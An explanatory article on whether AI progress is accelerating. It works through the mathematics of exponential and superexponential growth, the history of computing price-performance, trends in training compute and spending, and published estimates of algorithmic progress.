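# Is AI Progress Accelerating Faster Than Forecast? Trends in Compute, Algorithms and Capabilities, and How to Test for Acceleration

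## What does it mean to say that exponential growth is accelerating?

A quantity grows exponentially when it grows by the same percentage in every unit of time, as money does at a fixed rate of compound interest. The computation used to train the largest AI models, the efficiency of training methods, and the length of the tasks that models can complete have all grown roughly this way. Since 2024, some researchers have claimed that the percentage itself is rising. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI models, made such a claim on 5 November 2026, after an eleven-week study of internal data at Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes a passage in which METR estimated that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had grown since October 2025 at 1.9 times their earlier rate, with a 95% confidence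 interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

The claim that exponential growth is "accelerating" can mean several things, which lead to quite different expectations about next year. We can tell them apart with a little arithmetic and one formula.

### One curve on two scales

A quantity that starts at 1 and doubles every year reaches 1,024 after ten years and a little over a million after twenty. It doubles at the same rate throughout, but its curve seems to bend upwards at a particular moment when plotted on an ordinary scale, where equal distances represent equal amounts. The first fifteen years look almost flat and the last few rise steeply. The apparent bend depends on the range plotted. If the chart covers only the first ten years and its vertical axis stops at about a thousand, the curve has the same shape, but the bend appears around year eight.

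On a logarithmic scale, equal distances represent equal ratios, so 1, 2, 4 and 8 are evenly spaced and a quantity that doubles every year follows a straight line. The slope of that line is the growth rate. If C is the quantity and C' its rate of change, the growth rate is C'/C, and the doubling time is ln 2 (about 0.69) divided by the growth rate. Doubling every year is therefore a continuously compounded growth rate of about 0.69 per year, and a line twice as steep means doubling every six months.

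Any exponential growth in AI "keeps speeding up" on an ordinary scale, even if the growth rate is constant. A quantity that starts at 1 and doubles every year gains 1 in its first year and 512 in its tenth. Checking whether the acceleration is itself increasing doesn't help either. Differentiating e^(kt) just multiplies it by k, so when k is above zero, every derivative is positive.

*Jolting Technologies* (Orban, 2025) defines superexponential growth as growth with a positive third derivative, called a "jolt" by analogy with mechanics. This definition is too broad, because it includes ordinary exponential growth. It also includes t³, whose third derivative is always 6, even though its growth rate of 3/t keeps falling and each doubling takes 26% longer than the one before. Orban acknowledges that a positive third derivative does not guarantee shrinking doubling times, and that a rising growth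 rate (C'/C) does, but still uses the third derivative to detect jolts.

The quantity to look at is the second derivative of the logarithm. Differentiating ln C once gives the growth rate C'/C; differentiating again, by the quotient rule, gives

(ln C)'' = (C''C − C'²) / C²

For an exponential, C' is kC and C'' is k²C, so the two terms in the numerator cancel and the result is zero. For t³ it is −3/t². A positive value means that the growth rate is rising, the doubling time is shrinking and the line on a logarithmic scale bends upwards. Orban lists t·e^(kt) as a form of superexponential growth, and it does pull ever further ahead of e^(kt), but its growth rate is k + 1/t, which falls over time.

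With data at equal intervals, you can test for acceleration without calculus by taking three successive values, multiplying the first and third, and dividing by the square of the second. The series 2, 4, 8 gives 1, which means steady exponential growth. The series 2, 4, 16 gives 2, which means growth was faster in the second interval than in the first, though not necessarily that it will stay faster.

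### Four patterns

Each series below starts at 1 and doubles in its first year.

| Pattern | Year 0 | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 | Doublings gained each year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady exponential | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 |
| Level jump | 1 | 2 | 4 | 16 | 32 | 64 | 1, 1, 2, 1, 1 |
| Slope break | 1 | 2 | 4 | 16 | 64 | 256 | 1, 1, 2, 2, 2 |
| Continuously rising growth rate | 1 | 2 | 5.7 | 22.6 | 128 | 1,024 | 1, 1.5, 2, 2.5, 3 |

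The steady series supports only the claim that change is fast. Someone who extends its straight line on the logarithmic plot will forecast it correctly.

A level jump is a one-off gain, after which the old growth rate returns. It brings every later milestone forward by the same interval. Here that interval is one year, so the series reaches 1,024 in year 9 instead of year 10 and a million in year 19 instead of year 20. A slope break changes the growth rate permanently, so the lead over the original trend keeps widening. That series passes 1,024 in year 6 and a million in year 11. The series whose growth rate rises continuously passes the same milestones in year 5 and before the end of year 8, and forecasts that extend its latest slope will always be too low.

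Up to year 3, the level jump and the slope break have identical data, so only the next observation can distinguish them. Something close to this happened in 2026 with Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model that scored well above its predecessors. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi grants that the publicly released models alone could be explained by a single jump at Mythos with the pace otherwise unchanged, but thinks the unreleased models in METR's November report rule that out.

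Most published claims that AI progress is accelerating describe a slope break. *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, from the research group Epoch AI, reports that the best score on the group's index began to rise 90% faster in April 2024. Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* gives the rates as about 8 points a year before that month and about 15 after it. METR's factor of 1.9 also compares the rates before and after a date, in this case October 2025. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* quotes a claim that Anthropic's models made as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as between October 2023 and October 2025.

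People often use "second-order acceleration" both for such findings and for a continuously rising growth rate, but strictly the term fits only the latter. After a slope break, the logarithm is again a straight line, only steeper, so its second derivative is back at zero. The loose usage is understandable because comparing average rates before and after a date cannot distinguish the two patterns. If we split the table at the end of year 2, the average rate rises from 1 doubling a year to 2 in the slope-break series, and from 1.25 to 2.5 in the continuously rising series. Both averages double, although only the continuously rising series is still accelerating. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which describes the method behind the index, acknowledges that real accelerations may be more continuous than a test for one breakpoint assumes.

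### How a growth rate can keep rising

The mildest case is the log-quadratic curve, where the growth rate rises by the same amount each period. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, gives the example of a measure that grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after. If the pattern continued, the measure would follow e^(0.05t²), with t in months, and the second derivative of its logarithm would be constant at 0.1. The doubling time would fall from about seven months at the end of the first month to three weeks at the end of the tenth.

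In a double exponential, the growth rate grows by a constant percentage. For example, a series that starts at 1 and doubles once in the first year, twice in the second, four times in the third and eight times in the fourth goes 1, 2, 8, 128, 32,768. One has to take the logarithm twice to get a straight line. The futurist Ray Kurzweil thought he saw this shape in the long-run record of computing.

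A hyperbola, unlike an exponential, would reach infinity at a finite date. The simplest example is 1/(T − t), where t is the current time and T is that date. Its growth rate is also 1/(T − t), so the two rise together, and the quantity doubles each time half the remaining time passes. With four years to go, the first doubling takes two years, the second takes one year, the third takes six months, and infinitely many doublings occur before the four years are up.

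Rising growth rates are thus not evidence of hyperbolic growth. Log-quadratic and double exponential curves also have doubling times that shrink towards zero, but neither reaches infinity in finite time. Ord makes this point in response to the economics literature, where the standard equation allows only the hyperbolic kind of superexponential growth. The word "singularity" adds to the confusion because, as *From AGI to ASI* (2026) observes, people now apply it to any rapid take-off, including exponential ones with no mathematical singularity. Even for hyperbolic models, Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects growth to reach infinity. The model stops fitting before then, much as an exponential in biology turns out to be the lower half of an S-curve.

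These shapes can look very similar over a few years of data. In *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), Epoch AI compared several candidates, including a straight line, a line with one break, a quadratic, an exponential and a hyperbola. For the time horizon, one of the capability measures, it fitted these curves to the logarithm, so the exponential candidate meant a double exponential in hours. Where Epoch AI found acceleration, several upward-bending curves predicted later data about as well as the best candidate, and it declined to name a precise growth rate.

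The second derivative can also be negative. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fit an S-curve to the METR data on time horizons and place its inflection point in the past, which would mean the growth rate is already falling. They offer the fit more to show that the exponential forecasts are fragile than to make a forecast of their own. Researchers have argued for both signs within one year, which suggests that the data only weakly constrain the shape of the curve.

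### What is growing

The debate about AI progress mostly concerns four quantities. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (usually abbreviated FLOP) used to train a model. It is a count, so the definitions above apply to it directly.

Algorithmic progress is the fall over time in the training compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance. If reaching a given test score takes half as many operations as it did a year earlier, efficiency has doubled. Acceleration would mean that each halving takes less time than the one before.

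METR introduced the time horizon, which is the length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate, measured by the time a skilled human needs. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that this measure is useful because it puts one-second chores and eight-hour research problems on the same axis. A model's time horizon depends heavily on the success rate. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reported METR's first estimates for that model in December 2025 as 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% success and 27 minutes at 80%.

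The Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI, combines scores from 41 tests, by Epoch AI's count, into a single number for each model. The scale is arbitrary, and Epoch AI fixed it by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The scores in METR's November finding come from the AECI, Anthropic's version of this index.

The ECI needs separate handling because linear growth in ECI points is comparable to exponential growth in other measures. Chess ratings are similar. An Elo rating, as Ord points out, is the logarithm of a more basic measure of strength, so a program that gains 100 Elo points every year improves linearly in rating and exponentially in its odds of beating a fixed opponent. Epoch AI likewise intends equal gains in ECI points to be equally impressive anywhere on the scale, though *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum,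 objects that modelling assumptions determine the size of those steps.

For the ECI, then, acceleration means a positive second derivative of the score itself. Taking the logarithm first would be a mistake, because Epoch AI's choice of zero is arbitrary and affects percentage gains. A model series that climbs 15 points a year from 130 gains 11.5% in the first year and 10.3% in the second, so the logarithm would show a slowdown even though the score rises at a constant rate. Because the scale is arbitrary, a slope of 15 points a year is meaningful only relative to another slope, for example as a ratio of 15 to 8.

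ECI points can be roughly converted into doublings of the time horizon. When the index came out, about 5 points corresponded to one doubling. At that rate, 8 points a year means a doubling every seven and a half months, and 15 points a year means one every four months. The conversion cannot have held exactly throughout, because Epoch AI found that growth in the time horizon sped up by only 40%, in October 2024, while growth in the ECI sped up by 90%.

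## Has the growth of computing power sped up?

Computing power for AI can grow because engineers improve how much computation hardware delivers per dollar or because companies spend more. The long historical records, some of which begin with mechanical adding machines, track only computation per dollar. Training compute also depends on how much a company spends and how long it runs its chips. Researchers have claimed that the growth rates of both computation per dollar and training compute have risen, based on quite different evidence.

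### Computing per dollar in the twentieth century

The best-known claim that growth has sped up comes from Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*. He plotted the speed per $1,000 of 49 calculators and computers on a logarithmic scale, and the curve bent upwards. He estimated that speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by 2001. Moravec (1998), in *Faster than exponential growth in computing power*, had found a similar pattern in 150 machines. He reported a thousandfold gain between 1900 and 1940 and a millionfold gain between 1940 and 1980, which is equivalent to doubling every four years and then every two.

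Kurzweil explained the bend with a feedback loop. Let V be the computing power that a dollar buys and W the accumulated knowledge of how to build computers, and suppose that V is proportional to W. If better computers help engineers design the next ones, knowledge grows in proportion to V, and both grow exponentially at a constant rate. To get a rising rate, Kurzweil added N, the total spending on computing, and let knowledge grow in proportion to N times V. The growth rate of W is then proportional to N, so if spending grows exponentially, the growth rate does too. That is a double exponential. (The algebra in the 2001 essay goes astray here. Its final formula multiplies two exponents that each contain t, which gives a log-quadratic curve. The *Singularity is Near Appendix* has the right differential equation.)

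The curve he fitted to the data really is a double exponential:

calculations per second per $1,000 = 10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11)

Differentiating the exponent gives a doubling time of 4.1 years in 1900, 2.2 years in 1950 and 1.2 years in 2000. The growth rate doubles about every 57 years, so it rises by only 28% over any twenty years.

*Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (Nordhaus, 2007) covers more machines and finds a less regular pattern of growth. Nordhaus collected data on 253 devices, from the abacus to the personal computers of 2006, and estimated the cost of a standard unit of computation on each. He measured speed relative to a person calculating with pencil and paper. He then fitted connected straight lines to the logarithm of the cost, letting the slope change in 1945 and every ten years after.

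Before 1945 the cost of computing fell by 0.6% a year, with a standard error larger than the estimate. Between 1945 and 1955 it fell by 45% a year, measured as a logarithmic rate, so computing per dollar doubled every year and a half. The decline then slowed, decade by decade, to 22% a year between 1975 and 1985. The rate rose to 74% in the following decade and eased to 61% after 1995. A separate test for a single break in the trend placed it in 1944, though the neighbouring years fit almost as well.

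Nordhaus also gives two averages, 37% a year for 1945–1980 and 64% after 1980. The ten-year slopes suggest one slow decade followed by a very fast one, although the averages alone suggest that growth kept speeding up once computers were electronic. Swings that large between decades would hide a rise of 28% in twenty years.

By far the largest change came in the 1940s, but the pre-war measurements behind it are the least reliable in the record. Nordhaus found performance data for 32 technologies from before 1940 and considered the price and performance data reasonably reliable for only 12 of them. Estimates for early machines differ by as much as a factor of three. Nordhaus and Kurzweil also disagree about the period, since Kurzweil's doubling every three years from 1910 would have made computing about ten thousand times cheaper by 1950. Still, a threefold error is small compared with the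 change after the break, when computing became roughly ninety times cheaper in a decade. The break is real, but it happened only once, when electronics replaced gears and relays.

In *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2011) make the most careful statistical case that the growth rate is rising. They used six data series, which measure storage, bandwidth and calculation speed, each with and without an adjustment for cost. Five of the six go back to the nineteenth century. They kept only the points that set a record and fitted a family of curves with a shape parameter, λ. At λ = 0 the curve is an ordinary exponential, and below zero it is a hyperbola. They also allowed errors in nearby years to be correlated, because several good years in a row are weaker evidence of a new trend than the same number of independent observations.

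The estimated λ was significantly below zero in all six series, so Nagy and colleagues rejected the plain exponential. They then fitted a double exponential and an exponential with one break, and compared all the fits using the Bayesian information criterion, which favors close fits and penalizes extra parameters. The one-break curve scored better than the hyperbola in five of the six series, and the double exponential scored worse than the hyperbola in four. But the differences were too small to rank the three shapes, and the dates at which the hyperbolas reached infinity were too uncertain to be meaningful.

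Nagy and colleagues distrust the one-break curve because anyone who allows two trends has no reason to rule out a third. That is a fair objection to forecasting with it. For our question, the important result is that the one-break curve fits the record as well as a continuously rising growth rate does. Rejecting the plain exponential therefore does not show whether growth was still speeding up at the end. In a series that runs from mechanical calculators to integrated circuits, a change in the 1940s alone could be enough to reject the plain exponential.

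### Computing per dollar since 2000

The years since then are a better test of Kurzweil's curve, and it fits them poorly. Until about 2004, chip designers could double the number of transistors on a chip without raising its power consumption, a regularity known as Dennard scaling. When it ended, heat stopped clock speeds from rising. *Twenty-first century progress in computing* (Coyle and Hampton, 2023) extended Nordhaus's approach to 2022, using the standard SPEC tests of processor performance. For general-purpose processors running many integer tasks at once, the doubling time of performance per dollar rose from 1.2 years to 2.8 years after 2005 and to 5.9 years after 2015. On one of the four tests, which measures single floating-point tasks, the cost of computation even rose after 2015.

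The paper labels its rates as percentages, but they are slopes of a base-10 logarithm, so "5.1%" a year is a gain of about 12%. The abstract dates the slowdown to the mid-2010s, but three of the four cost regressions for general-purpose processors show it from 2005 as well.

AI runs mainly on graphics processing units (GPUs) and similar chips, which do many simple calculations in parallel, rather than on those processors. Epoch AI's *Trends in GPU price-performance* found that performance per dollar doubled about every 2.5 years across 470 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021. Coyle and Hampton fitted Epoch AI's GPU data with a change in trend in 2015 and found a slowdown there too, with the doubling time rising from 2.1 years to 3.7. Individual chips scatter widely around both trend lines.

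Epoch AI calculates performance per dollar by dividing the total performance of all the AI chips sold in a quarter by the money spent on them. From the start of 2023 to the end of 2025, performance per dollar grew by 49% a year (90% confidence interval 36% to 66%), doubling every 1.7 years.

| Period | Machines | Doubling time of computing per dollar | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 1945 | Mostly mechanical | No measurable trend | Nordhaus |
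| 1945–1955 | Electronic computers | 1.5 years | Nordhaus |
| 1955–1965 | Electronic computers | 1.6 years | Nordhaus |
| 1965–1975 | Electronic computers | 1.9 years | Nordhaus |
| 1975–1985 | Electronic computers | 3.2 years | Nordhaus |
| 1985–1995 | Electronic computers | 0.9 years | Nordhaus |
| 1995–2006 | Electronic computers | 1.1 years | Nordhaus |
| 2005–2015 | General-purpose processors | 2.8 years | Coyle and Hampton |
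| 2015–2022 | General-purpose processors | 5.9 years | Coyle and Hampton |
| 2006–2015 | GPUs | 2.1 years | Coyle and Hampton |
| 2015–2022 | GPUs | 3.7 years | Coyle and Hampton |
| 2023–2025 | AI chips | 1.7 years | Epoch AI |

The last two rows use different measures, so they are not good evidence of a new acceleration. The GPU figures count 32-bit arithmetic on chips of every kind, including gaming cards. The AI chip figures take into account the short number formats that AI uses heavily, and weight each chip by sales. Epoch AI's one longer comparison on the newer measure finds that Nvidia's GB300, which began selling in volume in 2025, delivers about 37 times as much performance per dollar as its P100 did in 2016. That is 5.2 doublings in roughly nine years, or one every 1.7 years, the same pace as in 2023–2025. The comparison covers only two chips, but it shows no sign of a change in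 pace.

Growth was uneven within those three years. Performance per dollar rose at only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers moved to Nvidia's new Blackwell generation. Anyone who tested for acceleration at the end of 2025 using only these twelve quarters would have found a lot of it because of this product cycle.

Some people still defend the double exponential. *Super-exponential versus exponential growth in compute price*, a post on the forum LessWrong, adds one recent graphics card to Kurzweil's chart and concludes that the trend essentially continued to 2023. One added point is a weak test, because the chart spans more than a century and so many powers of ten that a miss by a factor of a hundred hardly shows. Kurzweil's formula gives about 10^17 calculations per second per $1,000 for the end of 2025. The average AI chip bought then delivered about 9 × 10^13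 sixteen-bit operations per second per $1,000, roughly a thousandth of that figure. Even if four-bit operations are counted instead, the formula's figure is about three hundred times too high. The definition of a "calculation" is debatable, but that can hardly explain so large a gap.

### Training compute

*AI and Compute*, published in May 2018 by Amodei and Hernandez of OpenAI, made training compute famous by reporting a much faster trend. It estimated that the number of operations used in the largest training runs grew about 300,000-fold from AlexNet, an image classifier of 2012, to AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing program of 2017, doubling every 3.4 months. At that rate, training compute grows more than elevenfold every year.

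The trend broke almost as soon as OpenAI had described it. OpenAI estimated that AlphaGo Zero took about 2 × 10^23 operations, and GPT-3, the language model it released in May 2020, took about 3 × 10^23. That is less than one doubling in the 31 months between the two, when the 2018 rate would have produced nine.

*Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) re-examined the history using 123 systems. Training compute doubled roughly every 20 months until about 2010, then roughly every six months, or fourfold a year, which is still much slower than the OpenAI estimate. The paper also identified a group of very large models that appeared from late 2015. These initially used 10 to 100 times as much compute as other systems of the time, and their compute then doubled only about every ten months. The record therefore had a slope break around 2010 and,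 for the largest models, something like a level jump in 2015 followed by slower growth.

In 2024 Epoch AI revised the estimate again, raising growth in the compute used for the largest training runs to four- to fivefold a year. Even with that change, growth since 2010 stayed close to a constant exponential rate. Estimates for individual models fit this pattern. Epoch AI estimates that training took about 2 × 10^25 operations for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and about 5 × 10^26 for xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025. Growth was about 4.4-fold a year from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and about 3.9-fold a year from GPT-4 to Grok 4. Companies publish few of these numbers, so that difference is too small to show a slowdown.

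The 2018 rate had to end eventually. At one doubling every 3.4 months, compute would double almost 32 times in the nine years from October 2017 to October 2026. That would multiply the compute of AlphaGo Zero by about 3.6 billion, giving a training run of about 7 × 10^32 operations. Completing the run in a year would take about $260 trillion worth of chips at late-2025 prices, even running at full capacity, which is more than twice the annual output of the world economy. Growth of four to five times a year over the same period gives a factor of between about 260,000 and two million.

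### What money contributes

Sales of all AI chips show how the growth divides between spending and performance per dollar. To get the figures below, we added up the quarterly sales that Epoch AI lists, in constant 2025 dollars, and multiplied them by its figures for annual gains in performance per dollar.

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending on AI chips | $39 billion | $120 billion | $196 billion |
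| Spending, against the year before | – | × 3.1 | × 1.6 |
| Performance per dollar, against the year before | – | × 1.23 | × 1.91 |
| Computing power sold, against the year before | – | × 3.8 | × 3.1 |

In 2024 most of the growth in computing power came from higher spending. In 2025 better chips contributed more than spending did, and the total grew slightly less than in 2024. Growth in performance per dollar sped up sharply while growth in spending slowed sharply, so either measure alone would give a misleading picture of the total. These figures measure the peak speed of chips sold, not chips in use, and omit a few manufacturers. They also cover all uses, including running finished models for customers.

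For a single training run there is one more factor, the time the chips spend on it. Pilz and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, found that the hardware cost of the leading AI clusters doubled every year. Take that as the growth in spending, and take Epoch AI's 1.5 (rounded) for performance per dollar. If training compute grows 4.5-fold a year, the middle of Epoch AI's range, then

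2.0 (spending) × 1.5 (performance per dollar) × 1.5 (longer training) = 4.5

The last factor is what remains after dividing 4.5 by the other two, so it also includes any change in how fully a company uses its cluster. The inputs come from different years and sets of machines, and Pilz and colleagues' figure for the growth of cluster performance, about 2.5-fold a year, is lower than the 3.0 implied here. The split is therefore rough, but on these numbers hardware efficiency accounts for only about a quarter of the growth on a log scale, and spending for almost half.

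The growth can also be split by chip count instead of dollars. Rahman, in *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years*, estimates that 16-bit speed per chip has grown 36% a year, with further gains from shorter number formats. The rest must come from more chips and longer runs. On either split, better hardware alone gives far less than a fourfold increase a year.

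This is why a change in spending can make training compute grow faster even if chips improve no faster than before. When quantities multiply, their annual growth factors multiply too. If performance per dollar grows 1.5-fold a year while budgets and training times stay flat, training compute also grows 1.5-fold a year and doubles about every 20 months. If companies then start doubling their budgets every year, compute grows threefold a year and doubles in under eight months. If they also make training runs 50% longer each year, the doubling time drops to five and a half months. On a logarithmic chart, these changes appear as a sharp upward bend.

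Those made-up numbers are close to what Sevilla and colleagues found before and after 2010. The match doesn't prove that money caused the break, but it shows that a break of that size could happen without a speed-up in chip technology. Few people had a reason to spend much on training a neural network until deep learning took off.

If spending starts growing by a constant percentage each year, the growth rate of computing power rises once and then levels off. For it to keep rising, the growth rate of spending would also have to rise year after year. In Kurzweil's model, exponential spending is enough to keep the growth rate of computing power rising, because spending also makes chips improve faster. The record since 2005 offers little support for that link. Spending on AI chips has risen sharply, but their performance per dollar has doubled at about the pace one would have projected from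 the P100 in 2016.

The length of training runs will stop growing sooner than spending will. If a three-month run gets 50% longer each year, it will last a year after about three and a half years, and few companies would want to wait a year for a model that newer chips could train faster. If run lengths stopped growing and nothing else changed, growth in training compute would fall from 4.5-fold to threefold a year. Spending also has limits, since nine more annual doublings would take it from $196 billion in 2025 to about $100 trillion.

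On this evidence, the growth rate of training compute has risen once, around 2010, and has stayed near four- or fivefold a year since, well below the rate OpenAI announced in 2018. Performance per dollar of AI chips is also growing steadily, but more slowly than it did for computing in the 1990s. The strongest sign of a recent change is slower growth in the computing power of AI chips sold, which grew 3.8-fold in 2024 and 3.1-fold in 2025, but two growth figures with a product cycle between them are too few to establish a slowdown. If AI capabilities have improved faster since 2024, faster growth in compute is unlikely to be the reason.

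## Has algorithmic progress sped up?

If progress in capabilities has recently sped up without faster growth in compute, developers are probably getting more out of each operation. Published estimates of algorithmic progress have risen sharply, mostly because researchers changed what they measured. A 2020 estimate had the compute needed for a fixed level of performance falling 1.7-fold a year, and one from December 2025 had it falling almost 60-fold a year. A better argument that progress has sped up since 2024 depends on assumptions about compute that outsiders can't check.

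### Turning scores into compute savings

Nobody observes algorithmic progress directly. Researchers work out how much of the improvement in models extra compute can explain, and credit the rest to better methods. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Epoch AI did this with a straight line:

C = k · ln F + b

Here C is a model's capability score, F is its training compute, and k is how much the score rises when ln F rises by one. The remaining term, b, stands for the quality of the methods. (The scores are on the paper's original scale, where GPT-4 has 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65, not in ECI points.)

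Estimating k requires models that differ in little besides compute. Epoch AI used three families from Meta (Llama, Llama 2 and Llama 3.1), each with four models that share a training recipe. The average slope within the families was 0.168. With k fixed at this value, b for any other model is C − k · ln F, and b rose by 0.297 a year among frontier models.

When b rises, a developer can reach the same score with less compute. Setting the old and new scores equal and solving for the ratio of old to new compute gives

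exp(Δb/k) = exp(0.297/0.168) ≈ 5.9

so the compute needed falls about sixfold a year. Because k divides the exponent, a modest error in k changes the answer a great deal.

| Family used to estimate k | k | Δb per year | Compute saving per year (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 4× (1–10) |
| Llama | 0.18 | 0.30 | 5× (2–10) |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.12 | 0.40 | 20× (7–50) |

Together, the intervals run from 1 to 50. Epoch AI was suspicious of the Llama 3.1 figure but found no strong reason to drop it.

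A lower k also raises Δb, since whatever compute doesn't explain goes to methods. If the frontier score rises by c a year while training compute grows by a factor G, then Δb = c − k · ln G, and the formula becomes

saving per year = exp(c/k) / G

The numerator is how much compute would have had to grow to produce the whole gain in score by itself, and G is how much it actually grew. Epoch AI's frontier trend of 0.55 a year, with compute growing 4.5-fold, gives 26.4/4.5, or 5.9 again.

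### Six years of estimates

The older estimates cover only the period before developers began training models to reason at length. According to Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) re-implemented 15 image classifiers and found that the compute needed to match AlexNet had fallen 44-fold. Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, instead fitted a statistical model to published results. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach interactive model* gives their rate of progress as 0.4 orders of magnitude, or 2.5-fold, a year. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, applied a similar method to language models from 2012–2023 and found that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved every eight months.

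The highest estimate comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by the technical governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The lowest recent estimate comes from *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, for which Patel and Han (2026) trained small models with the methods and data of successive years. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) also uses small experiments and extrapolates the results to larger scales. Epoch AI's newsletter essay *The least understood driver of AI progress* surveys the field and adds its author's guess.

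| Published | Source | Domain and period | Method | Compute saving per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Hernandez and Brown | Images, 2012–2019 | Retraining to AlexNet's accuracy | 1.7× |
| 2022 | Erdil and Besiroglu | Images | Statistical model | 2.5× (1.8–6.0) |
| 2024 | Ho and colleagues | Language, 2012–2023 | Statistical model | 2.8× (1.5–64, with later data) |
| 2025 | Epoch AI | Language, many benchmarks | k from model families | 6× (1–50) |
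| 2025 | MIRI | Language, 2023–2025 | Least compute at each score | 16× (median) or 57× (weighted mean) |
| 2025, revised 2026 | Gundlach and colleagues | Language, 2012–2023 | Experiments, extrapolated | 2.1× |
| 2026 | Epoch AI | Language, all training | Informal guess | 10× (2–50) |
| 2026 | Patel and Han | Small language models, 2019–2025 | Controlled training runs | 1.6× (1.5–1.7) |

The ranges mix 80% and 95% intervals, and Patel and Han's covers only one standard deviation either way.

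The estimates rise until 2025, but the domain, the test or the method changed at almost every step. Changing the method alone can produce nearly as wide a range. Epoch AI tried several methods on its 2025 data. Estimating k from all models at once gave 2.7-fold or 3.5-fold a year, depending on which models counted as the frontier, and an ordinary regression gave 20-fold. Direct comparisons of models with similar scores gave a median of about 10-fold, with individual results from 2-fold to 400-fold.

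Estimates of algorithmic progress also depend on the performance level chosen. In image recognition, Erdil and Besiroglu found that compute requirements halved every 7.7 months at 60% accuracy but every 0.67 months at 88%. The second rate would be a 250,000-fold saving each year. Early methods might need almost unlimited compute to reach a hard target, so nearly all of the gain is credited to better methods. Estimates can therefore rise as researchers move to harder benchmarks, even if progress is steady.

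MIRI's method is also sensitive to individual models. For each score on an index of ten benchmarks, it takes the first model to reach that score and each later model that did so with less compute than any before it, then fits a line to their compute over time. The slopes range from about 2-fold to 30,000-fold a year. The steepest starts with xAI's Grok 3, because a model with a much lower compute estimate matched its score about a week later. MIRI recalculated after leaving out influential models one at a time and still found fast progress at most levels, so the median of 16-fold a year is more reliable than the extremes. Epoch AI gives a more extreme example. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with a fifth of the compute, which works out at 5^12, or 244 million-fold, a year, mostly because Grok 4 was so inefficient.

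MIRI measured catch-up, meaning how quickly others can cheaply reproduce an existing capability. Forecasting the frontier instead requires an estimate of how much further a developer with a given amount of compute could get by using better methods. Catch-up can be much faster because followers can learn from the leader's model.

### Compute and ideas grew together

Developers found better methods in the same years in which they bought more chips, so the two effects are hard to separate with a regression on historical data. Estimating k from all models together makes this worse. Because later models had both more compute and better methods, the estimate attributes too much of the improvement to compute and makes algorithmic progress look slower than it was. Comparing models within a family avoids the problem, but Epoch AI had only twelve such models.

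*Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (Whitfill, 2025) points out another source of error. Ho and colleagues assumed that the quality of methods depends only on the calendar year, but it also differs between labs, and labs decide how much to train after seeing how well their methods work. A lab with excellent methods might use less data because it can outperform its competitors without more. The regression would then underestimate what data contributes and overestimate algorithmic progress. If the labs with the best methods also use the most data, the error goes the other way.

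To see how large the error could be, Whitfill simulated data in which efficiency grew 45% a year, using the dates and dataset sizes of the models Ho and colleagues studied. The regression gave a growth rate of 93% when the correlation between method quality and dataset size was −0.5, and 16.5% when it was +0.5. The real data may have a negative correlation, since Ho and colleagues estimated the exponent that governs returns to data at about 0.04, compared with 0.37 in controlled experiments. Taken at face value, that gap would mean their estimate overstates the rate of progress about ninefold. Whitfill calls this analysis a first pass, and Ho and colleagues attribute the gap to the scale of the models in their data.

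A constant bias would distort the estimated rate of progress without making it appear to accelerate, but there is no reason to expect the bias to stay constant. In Whitfill's simulation, a shift in the correlation from +0.5 to −0.5 would make steady 45% growth look more than five times as fast as before.

### Savings that depend on scale

So far b has shifted the whole line upwards, so a new method saves the same proportion of compute for a small model as for a large one. If a method makes the line steeper, the saving grows with scale. Gundlach and colleagues found such a growing saving for the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, when they compared it with the LSTM, which was standard before 2017. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Most later refinements to the Transformer saved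 about the same proportion of compute at every scale, and less than tenfold in total.

Extrapolated to the compute levels of 2023, the total saving since 2012 comes to 3,360-fold:

352 (LSTM to early Transformer) × 3.7 (a better balance of model size and data) × 2.6 (everything else) ≈ 3,360

The first two factors depend on the size of the training run and make up 88% of the gain on a log scale. For a run of only 10^16 operations, the same eleven years of progress might reduce the compute needed by a factor of just 20.

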